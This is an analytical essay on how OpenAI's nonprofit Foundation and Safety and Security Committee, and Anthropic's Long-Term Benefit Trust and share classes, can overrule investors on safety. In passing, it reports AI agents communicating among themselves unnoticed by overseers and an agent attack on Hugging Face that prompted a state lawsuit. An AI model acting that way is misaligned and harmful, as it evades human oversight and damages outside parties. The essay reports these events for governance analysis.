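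Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony that is harder to reconcile with the idea of a nonprofit guarding safety. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". The question was about research, and a nonprofit can oversee safety without doing research itself. Still, Not For Private Gain raises a reasonable concern that Taylor left out the nonprofit's oversight role, the main thing the attorneys general had negotiated to protect.

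Musk lost the case (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*), which left the October 2025 structure in place. His loss is not evidence that the structure works, because he sued over OpenAI's change into a for-profit business rather than over how the committee handles releases. He also owned a competitor, xAI, which he has since merged with SpaceX. For anyone studying the committee, Kolter's testimony was probably more useful than the outcome of the trial, because OpenAI had disclosed so little about what the committee does.

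### Two boards with nearly the same members

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed each of OpenAI's commitments. It concluded, based on Kolter's testimony, that OpenAI was keeping its commitment to let the committee halt releases. Its main criticism concerned the people who hold that power.

At the time, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so if the Foundation's board had to decide whether to discipline OpenAI Group's directors, nine of its members would be judging themselves. On questions outside safety, their duties in the two roles can conflict, because Foundation directors must serve the mission while company directors must give weight to stockholders' financial interests. The memorandum requires them to take yearly training on the difference from outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

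Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten did:

| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI; invests in companies that supply or work with it |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer |
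| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |

OpenAI appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the choice to a possible stock market listing. A customer's chief executive may have less at stake in a release than an investor, and may want OpenAI to be careful with a product that the bank relies on. But the memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent and lets that same board decide who qualifies. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the deal, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president,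 Greg Brockman, all owned shares in Cerebras.

The Foundation has its own financial interest. Nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, so a delay that cut OpenAI Group's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion when the deal closed. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of nearly 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the committee toward speed. The money would go to charity rather than to the directors, but a director could sincerely believe that a faster release would pay for more medical research.

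### Part-time overseers

The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company that releases several models a year. In September, the group Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. The group relied on public information, so the Foundation may have had help it had not announced.

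If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation can borrow them from OpenAI Group. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation free access to the employees, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A shortage of staff would therefore be partly the fault of the Foundation's directors, most of whom also help run the company that would have to supply the staff. Borrowed employees would also be checking the work of their own employer, and might own its shares.

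Not For Private Gain has the greatest doubts about the months before the attack on Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating with one another as early as May 2026. The group could not establish whether anyone told the committee, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions to keep testing. A committee that depends on the company for information can act only on the warnings it receives. Kolter has the right to see everything that OpenAI Group's directors see, but that would not have helped if the directors had not been warned either.

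OpenAI answered some of this indirectly when it said after the attack that the committee would oversee its investigation. But it did not respond when CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to LAist. TechCrunch also got no answer in September 2026 when it asked for Kolter's view of the company's safety practices after the incidents. According to Sizov, Kolter had not commented publicly on them.

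### A second director who serves only the nonprofit

The Foundation's closest response on the overlapping boards was to appoint a new director. The memorandum gave it until late October 2026 to have at least one more director, besides the committee's chair, who did not also serve on OpenAI Group's board. On September 9 it chose Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He also joined the SSC and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer without a vote. The Foundation said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

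Christiano is hard to dismiss as a director chosen for being friendly to OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these figures were very uncertain. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the public should judge developers by behavior that outsiders can verify.

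His appointment met the condition about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. This overlap matters less for an individual release, since the committee holds the approval right and two of its members now have no duty to OpenAI Group's stockholders. It would matter more in a serious dispute between the committee and the company, because the Foundation's board set the committee's powers and the memorandum assumes that the Foundation can change them, as long as it notifies Bonta's office first.

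Christiano's standard of verifiable behavior is hard to apply while OpenAI publishes so little about the committee. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report demonstrating progress toward its mission at least once a year, but sets no exact date. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to explain when the committee has delayed a model, what staff it has and how it learned of the incidents. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to include any of that.

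### Whether the powers would survive a listing

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 without having decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has since signalled that the company will hold off on listing for now.

A public listing would not formally change the Foundation's powers. They last as long as the Foundation holds its OpenAI Class N shares, and new public stockholders could not take those shares away. OpenAI Group also could not weaken the rights attached to the shares without the Foundation's written approval. A two-thirds majority to remove a director might also be harder to gather with thousands of small stockholders.

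The Foundation could still give up these powers, because the memorandum lets its board decide whether to surrender the OpenAI Class N shares. Nine of the board's 11 members are also directors of the company, which would have a financial reason to want the shares surrendered if bankers said that public investors would pay more for a company without a nonprofit in charge. The board would have to justify the surrender as good for the mission, and an attorney general could challenge it.

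The committee's approval right may be easier to weaken because it rests on a contract rather than shares. OpenAI must promptly send Bonta's office any material amendment to that contract, but it could do so after both sides have signed. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the contract and the OpenAI Class N powers would survive a listing. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the whole agreement before any listing, including whether it protects the Foundation's independence.

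### California goes to court

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack on Hugging Face resulted from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has published a detailed technical report and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

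The suit shows that an attorney general will sue the nonprofit as well as the company. But Bonta's office announced claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which a state could bring against a company with no nonprofit above it. These claims do not directly test the mission-only clause or the committee's powers. The suit also came four months after the attack.

As part of the dispute, Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Under the memorandum, senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must keep the office informed about its operations in good time. If the complaint is accurate, the state had a year of that access and still did not learn what it needed to know about how OpenAI was testing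 its models.

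## Who can overrule investors at Anthropic?

Two groups can overrule Anthropic's investors, though the company has no nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else that stockholders decide. The Trust dates from 2023, and Anthropic added the founders' share much later, after it had begun preparing to sell shares to the public.

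That sale has now happened. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### A stockholder that cannot profit

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C round of private investment. It amended its charter to create a new class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the Trust. Class T has no claim on the company's profits, but it gives the Trust the right to elect and remove directors.

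Anthropic gave the Trust its board seats in stages, tied to dates and to amounts of money raised, and promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Going slowly would let the company correct mistakes in an experimental design. Anthropic also believed that young companies often work best when they have few people to consult.

The Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit named people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's public benefit purpose. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This is weaker than the rule at OpenAI, whose charter requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

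Investors do not choose the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The Trust also has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the company's prospectus as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It has to work through the directors it elects. In 2023, Anthropic gave the example that the Trust could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. The company must also notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, which gives the trustees time to act.

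### Could stockholders switch the Trust off?

As Anthropic's lawyers explained, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the rules for this override "failsafe" provisions and said the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained seats, but it did not say how large they were.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic cited the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety first, but it had not published the Trust Agreement, which governs the trustees, or the size of the investor majority that could overrule them. If a handful of large investors could reach that majority, the trustees could not do anything those investors strongly opposed.

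One reader objected that nobody calls the US president powerless just because Congress can override a veto. Another replied that a veto is worth little when the other party has a disciplined supermajority. The second reader's argument is stronger, because the comparison suggests the Trust has power only if Anthropic's stockholders are too divided to reach the threshold for overruling it.

Stein-Perlman also worried about a clause that lets the company, and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the Trust's terms. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. He had not verified this, but it makes sense, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for misconduct, so somebody else needs that right.

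He became less worried after studying the company's charter. He tentatively thought its threshold for transferring the Class T stock was very reasonable, though he could not tell from public records how many votes each investor had.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), later examined the charter as amended in September 2026. The charter contained no rule that let stockholders override the Trust against its will. A supermajority of several classes of stockholders could convert Class T into ordinary shares, but only if the Trust consented. The writer concludes that the investor override must be in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of early October.

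So the charter gives investors less power over the Trust than Stein-Perlman feared, but his complaint about secrecy still stands. To judge how strong the Trust is, an outsider would need to know how large a majority the Trust Agreement requires and whose shares count toward it. The protection provided by an 85% threshold, for example, would depend heavily on whether the founders' shares counted.

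The charter also refers to a second unpublished document, a Voting Agreement that the Trust appears to have signed. This agreement could oblige the trustees to appoint particular directors, as loops points out. There is no evidence that it does, but Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the agreement.

Secrecy is a separate issue from whether an override is a good idea. According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter see the override as the key difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's, and in their paper they prefer Anthropic's.

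### A majority with an empty seat

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. It added that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority, well before the four years were up. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when he reviewed whether the Trust really elected a majority.

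Later events support his caution. In May Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned, which ended the Trust's majority among sitting directors after about a month. The trustees had still not replaced him in early October. Three of the six directors then on the board, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan, held Trust seats. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

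The September charter let the chief executive break a three-to-three board tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. By leaving one seat empty, the Trust had therefore given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in any dispute between its three directors and the other three.

The trustees had been slow to fill seats before. Two of the original five left, Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and Stein-Perlman complained at the time that the Trust had replaced neither. The Trust's only real power is to choose people, so it loses much of its power when it leaves seats empty.

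Older versions of the charter also limited the Trust. For certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, the company needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred investors. Even with all its seats filled, the Trust's side would have had only four of the seven directors, or 57%, so it could not have approved anything on that list without another director's help. loops found that this rule was gone from the September charter.

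### Five kinds of share

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the securities regulator on June 1. According to a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first draft left control with the Trust and had no founders' share. A later draft added one, called Class F. Reuters reported on Class F in September, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

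The public prospectus of October 26 set out five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of them in detail, and *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) covers the employees' class.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes |
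| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the Trust does not elect | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally no other vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| Anthropic Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

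Even if every Class A holder votes against the founders, the founders win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Their 50.1% is fixed, so selling more Class A shares only divides the remaining 49.9% among more people.

The founders' margin would be wider in practice because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founder holdings that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion, or roughly $20 billion per founder. Unlike the trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, the founders would each still have about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged.

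Four people can direct the founders' 50.1%. Founder LLC, which owns the Class F share, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each has one vote and the majority decides how to cast all 50.1%. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. A founder can keep a say in Class F even after giving away 98% of their shares.

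As founders leave, fewer of them are needed for a majority. If only three remained, two could outvote every other stockholder in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

If there is no majority among the founders, their Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three over a proposal, and 60% of Class A votes favor it. The Class F votes then also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. Ordinary stockholders decide a general vote only when the founders are split like this. The lawyer writing for Legal 500 had not expected Anthropic to let the public break ties.

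With 50.1% of the vote, the founders can fill three board seats, but they can never elect or remove the Trust's four directors. When the company listed, the preferred investors lost one of those three seats, which was the only one they could fill by themselves.

Anthropic put its founders' control in the prospectus before it sold the first public share, which helped legally because anyone who disliked the arrangement could decline to buy. Legal 500 contrasts Anthropic with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders tried to add similar control seven years after listing and ended up in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Newmark and Buckmaster made much the same mistake at craigslist when they waited until after taking eBay's money.

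### What the public bought

Few investors seem to have declined to buy. Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on November 18, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier. It sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. Six technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately.

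Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and closed the day at just over $97, still 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, excluding shares it may still have to issue. That implies roughly 13 billion existing shares, of which the newly sold ones were only about 7%. New public stockholders would therefore have been a small minority even if every share had carried one vote. Class F mainly protects the founders from the combined votes of everyone else, including venture investors from before the listing.

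Investors are used to founders who keep control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. A trust that elects most of the board is much rarer, and investors' willingness to buy on these terms is mild evidence that such a structure need not deter them. But they bought during a boom, before the Trust had imposed a large loss on them.

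### Investors want a delayed model released

Imagine that Anthropic's board holds back a finished model for six months, and that its biggest investors want it released at once.

Amazon and Google each own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares give them almost no vote. The shares convert to Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyer's votes then come out of the same 49.9% as everyone else's.

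The Class A holders could propose a resolution demanding the model's release or try to elect different directors. If four founders support the delay, both attempts fail. If the founders side with investors, the resolution passes, but the model is still not released, because Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business and the Class A holders can't replace the four Trust directors.

Stockholders could then sue. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need only $2 million of stock to do so, or about 21,000 shares at the first day's closing price. But the legal safe harbor for directors of public benefit corporations would probably defeat the suit.

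The investor override in the Trust Agreement is more drastic because it would change or remove the Trust, and investors would then still have to get their own people onto the board. Investors may also be unable to use it. If the Class F share counts in that vote, everyone else together cannot reach half the votes without the founders, and the override requires a supermajority.

Investors are left with financial pressure and persuasion. They could sell their shares or refuse to provide more capital, which would hurt a company that had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. They could also try to win over the three directors whom the Trust does not elect. If the Trust had left its fourth seat empty again, those three could force a tie, which the chief executive would break under the September charter. With all seven seats filled, the four Trust directors can keep the delay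 in place if they all want it.

### The Trust wants a stricter board

The trustees might also start a dispute if they decide that the directors they elected are approving releases too easily, perhaps after an incident the company should have prevented.

The trustees can, without anyone's permission, remove any of the four Class T directors and elect people who will demand more testing. Neither the investors nor the founders get a vote on this.

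A stricter board could then delay a model, order new safeguards or replace the chief executive. The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit notes, but four directors can outvote three. The Trust's power is broader than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because it extends to every decision the board can make, but it is also slower and less precise. The committee can refuse to approve a particular model, whereas the Trust has to find new directors, brief them and hope that they judge the model as it would.

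Directors do not have to follow the trustees' wishes. Each director owes the balancing duty individually and may honestly conclude from the evidence that the model should be released. The trustees can remove that director too, but if they do this repeatedly over single products, good candidates will be hard to find. Anthropic also said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions.

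The trustees also depend on the information they receive. The notice rules that loops describes cover events such as transferring a powerful model, but not everything a worried trustee would want to know about. A trustee who first learns about a dangerous release from the news can change only later decisions.

### The founders and the Trust disagree

The hardest case is a conflict between the two groups that can overrule investors. For example, the Trust's four directors might vote to stop training a new model, while the founders think that stopping would let a less careful rival take the lead.

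The Trust's directors can outvote the rest of the board four to three. The founders' 50.1% does not change this, because it does not extend to those directors.

Some decisions, such as dropping public benefit status, need the approval of both the board and the stockholders. The founders can block these decisions with their 50.1%, and the Trust's directors can block them by refusing board approval. So neither the founders nor the Trust can abandon the company's public purpose alone.

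According to Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, the founders can also overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees. The employees' role comes from Class E, whose votes depend almost entirely on the number of shares that employees have pledged to charity. NDTV Profit describes Class E as voting on "limited matters", and Popular AI refers to "specified protections".

Those descriptions leave open how large a majority the founders and employees need, and whether they could abolish the Trust's seats or only reduce its powers. The founders cannot do either with their 50.1% alone, or they would not need the employees. An ordinary board election would not work either, because neither Class F nor Class E elects the Trust's directors. The most likely route is a change to the charter terms that give Class T its powers.

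If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed the Trust's position considerably. Under the September charter, nobody could convert the Trust's share without the trustees' agreement. After the listing, the trustees are well protected from public investors but must keep the support of either the founders or a large part of the staff.

This may still be a reasonable design. Trustees can make mistakes, and founders and employees know more about the models than part-time outsiders do. Employees who care about the mission might refuse to help founders who had become reckless. But founders and employees own a lot of stock, so a safety decision that cost the company billions would financially hurt the people who can overrule it. At OpenAI in 2023, employees helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman.

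The founders might instead want to delay a model that the Trust directors want to release. Because the founders run the company day to day, they could hold the model back, and the board would have to order its release or replace them. Anthropic's structure lets particular people make the final decision, so it protects safety only as long as those people care about safety.

### When the founders leave

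Class F has no expiry date and ends only if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world, which would make the founders' control permanent for most practical purposes.

When Class F ends, Class E ends with it. The founders and employees then lose their joint power over the Trust, and Class A holders gain all the general vote. Anthropic would look much more like an ordinary listed company, except that the Trust would still elect most of its directors through Class T, which also has no expiry date.

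Anthropic's staggered board then provides another defense. Its directors are divided into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL. Companies once used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win several annual elections to replace all the directors. If one of the three seats outside the Trust's control comes up each year, a buyer with every Class A share would need three elections to fill them all, and would still face four directors elected by the Trust.

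Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Trust. If the Class T shares passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the company's rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. This safeguard is much weaker, because the balancing duty seldom forces a board to put safety first.

The Trust is therefore likely to matter most after the founders have gone. While they remain, the Trust can outvote them on the board, but they may be able to overrule it with their employees' help. After they leave, the only known way to overrule the Trust would be the investor override, if that survives. Anthropic has kept the threshold for that override private.

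### Who the trustees are

The Trust's power is to choose people, so a lot depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic says that they should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The original five fitted this description fairly well. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The other three, Kanika Bahl, Neil "Buddy" Shah and Zach Robinson, led charities.

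Only Shah remains. He chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and was previously a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up, joined in October. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its public prospectus.

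None of the four built a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic could fairly answer that the trustees' job is to pick sound directors and resist pressure, not to test models. Bernanke led a central bank that is supposed to ignore politicians who want low interest rates before an election. Fontaine and Stubbs know the national security side of AI risk better than most company directors do. An AI researcher might also find it harder to act against the company's leaders because of friends, old colleagues or financial interests there.

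That answer would be more convincing if the trustees had put AI safety specialists on the board. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan has some relevant experience, because a drug company cannot sell a product until regulators are satisfied that it is safe and effective, and he must have seen many expensive delays. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee has to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell it whether a test result is alarming. OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano.

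The committee for nominations and corporate governance is even closer to management. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having to make this committee independent. Anthropic has used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, the chief executive's sister and one of the seven people who direct the founders' share.

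## What can a developer agree with its investors in advance?

Anthropic's founders and trustees can outvote its investors, but they cannot make investors put in more money, and some investors are also suppliers that the company must pay. A developer can reduce financial pressure from investors by agreeing terms with them before it takes their money. It can limit what they earn, sell them shares without votes, keep them off the board, warn them that safety may cost them money, or withhold part of the technology from them. OpenAI tried several of these terms and has since dropped some of them. Both companies have also signed contracts that add to the financial pressure, because the payments are due whether or not a new model is on sale.

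### A limit on returns

By 2019 OpenAI wanted to spend billions of dollars on computing, and it thought no existing legal form would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. It therefore announced a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and any returns above that belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit. The first round of investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could earn up to 100 times their investment.

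An investor who put in $10 million could therefore get back at most $1 billion. If the stake would have been worth $3 billion without the cap, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion.

The cap does a good job of sharing out a huge success. It does less to make investors patient about safety. Suppose a delay lowers the value of that $10 million stake by 10%:

| Uncapped value before the delay | Uncapped value after | Investor loses | Nonprofit loses |
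|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $450 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1.05 billion | $945 million | $55 million | $50 million |
| $3 billion | $2.7 billion | Nothing | $300 million |

The cap changes what an investor wants only when the investor's stake is near or above the limit. If the stake is worth $500 million, a safety decision that reduces profit costs the investor as much as it would without a cap, so the investor has the same reason to object. If the stake is worth $3 billion, the investor loses nothing, and the whole cost falls on a nonprofit that exists to put the mission first.

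Investors who think they might reach the cap will take it into account before they do. For example, a company might have to choose between a careful plan that is certain to make an investor's stake worth $500 million and a reckless plan with a 10% chance of making it worth $10 billion and a 90% chance of making it worth nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $1 billion on average, twice as much as the careful one. With a $1 billion cap, it is worth 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, so the investor should prefer the careful plan.

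A lower cap limits an investor's returns sooner. OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor and expected it to fall in later rounds, and Altman said in 2021 that it was down to single digits. But in 2023 The Economist reported a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment doubles in about four years and passes 600 times in ten, and a stake still below the cap never reaches it if the stake grows by less than 20% a year.

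A cap also doesn't determine who makes the decisions. In 2019, OpenAI addressed this separately by allowing only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the company, and by letting only directors without one vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That was stricter than Delaware's conflict-of-interest rule for directors of public benefit corporations.

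### "In the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the investors' paperwork. In later paperwork for a subsidiary called OpenAI Global, it warned investors that they might lose all the money they put in, and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The company had no obligation to make a profit and could reinvest all of its cash.

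An investor who had signed this warning would struggle to sue OpenAI for holding back a model, or to claim that the delay was a surprise. The warning probably also deterred some of the investors most likely to complain.

Warning investors that they might lose their money did not stop those who remained from protecting it in other ways. Microsoft helped to get Altman reinstated in November 2023 even though it had no seat on OpenAI's board. A sensible investor who believes such a warning may look for more influence.

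### How the cap came off

New investors got that influence by attaching conditions to their money. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly turn their stakes into debt if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

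These investors did not need a vote to change OpenAI's governance, because they could offer a great deal of money on the condition that the company changed its structure. The purple box bound only people who had already invested, so it could not prevent new investors from setting that condition.

OpenAI said that it had to restructure to raise enough capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded. In October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline, it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft, venture capital firms, employees and the OpenAI Foundation all now hold equity that grows in proportion. Investors did not get everything OpenAI had proposed, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that the nonprofit keep control.

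OpenAI seems to have removed the cap at about the time when it might have started to limit investors' returns. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, for example, they would have reached 100 times their money at $300 billion, and by October 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion. Later share sales would have diluted their stakes, so they may not quite have reached that multiple.

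Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how large one expects OpenAI to become. As a simplified example, suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, but its 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The old terms are better for the nonprofit once payouts pass about $1.35 trillion (1 ÷ 0.74). This example leaves out the Foundation's warrant, which would narrow the gap, but outsiders can't calculate by how much because OpenAI had not said how many shares it covers.

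According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued at the time that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) criticized the plan to lift the cap as another step away from OpenAI's original mission. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a large share would have been worthless to the nonprofit if investors had refused to fund a capped company. But that would mean the cap could last only until OpenAI needed money from people who disliked it. Even in 2019, OpenAI had written that it might update the structure as the world changed.

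### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

Anthropic has never had a profit cap like OpenAI's, so it tells public investors about sacrificing profit mainly in its prospectus. The company describes how it handles AI risk as a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to the Hindustan Times. It also says it cannot assure buyers that it will achieve its stated purpose, the Los Angeles Times notes. Buyers who read this alongside the rules on who elects the board could expect Anthropic to delay or abandon some profitable opportunities.

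Such statements help protect the company legally, because a buyer who has read them can hardly claim that it hid the risk. They vary in how directly they address the cost of being careful, and they do not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. According to CBS News, for example, Anthropic warns that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, but this warning does not commit it to wait.

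Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as normal as possible. He also thinks the company was telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. An investor could later quote that part of the prospectus to argue against pausing the kind of research that most worries safety experts.

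Dario Amodei was much more direct on November 19, the day trading began. He wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors in the offering had agreed to buy the night before. They had some idea of his views, because in September he had publicly called for the industry to slow down, but if there is a dispute, their lawyers will read the prospectus first.

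### Money without votes

Selling an investor non-voting shares is the simplest way to keep it out of safety decisions, and may be the most effective. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion. It holds Class N shares, Anthropic's class for strategic partners. Amazon has no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, and it cannot own more than 12% of the company, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

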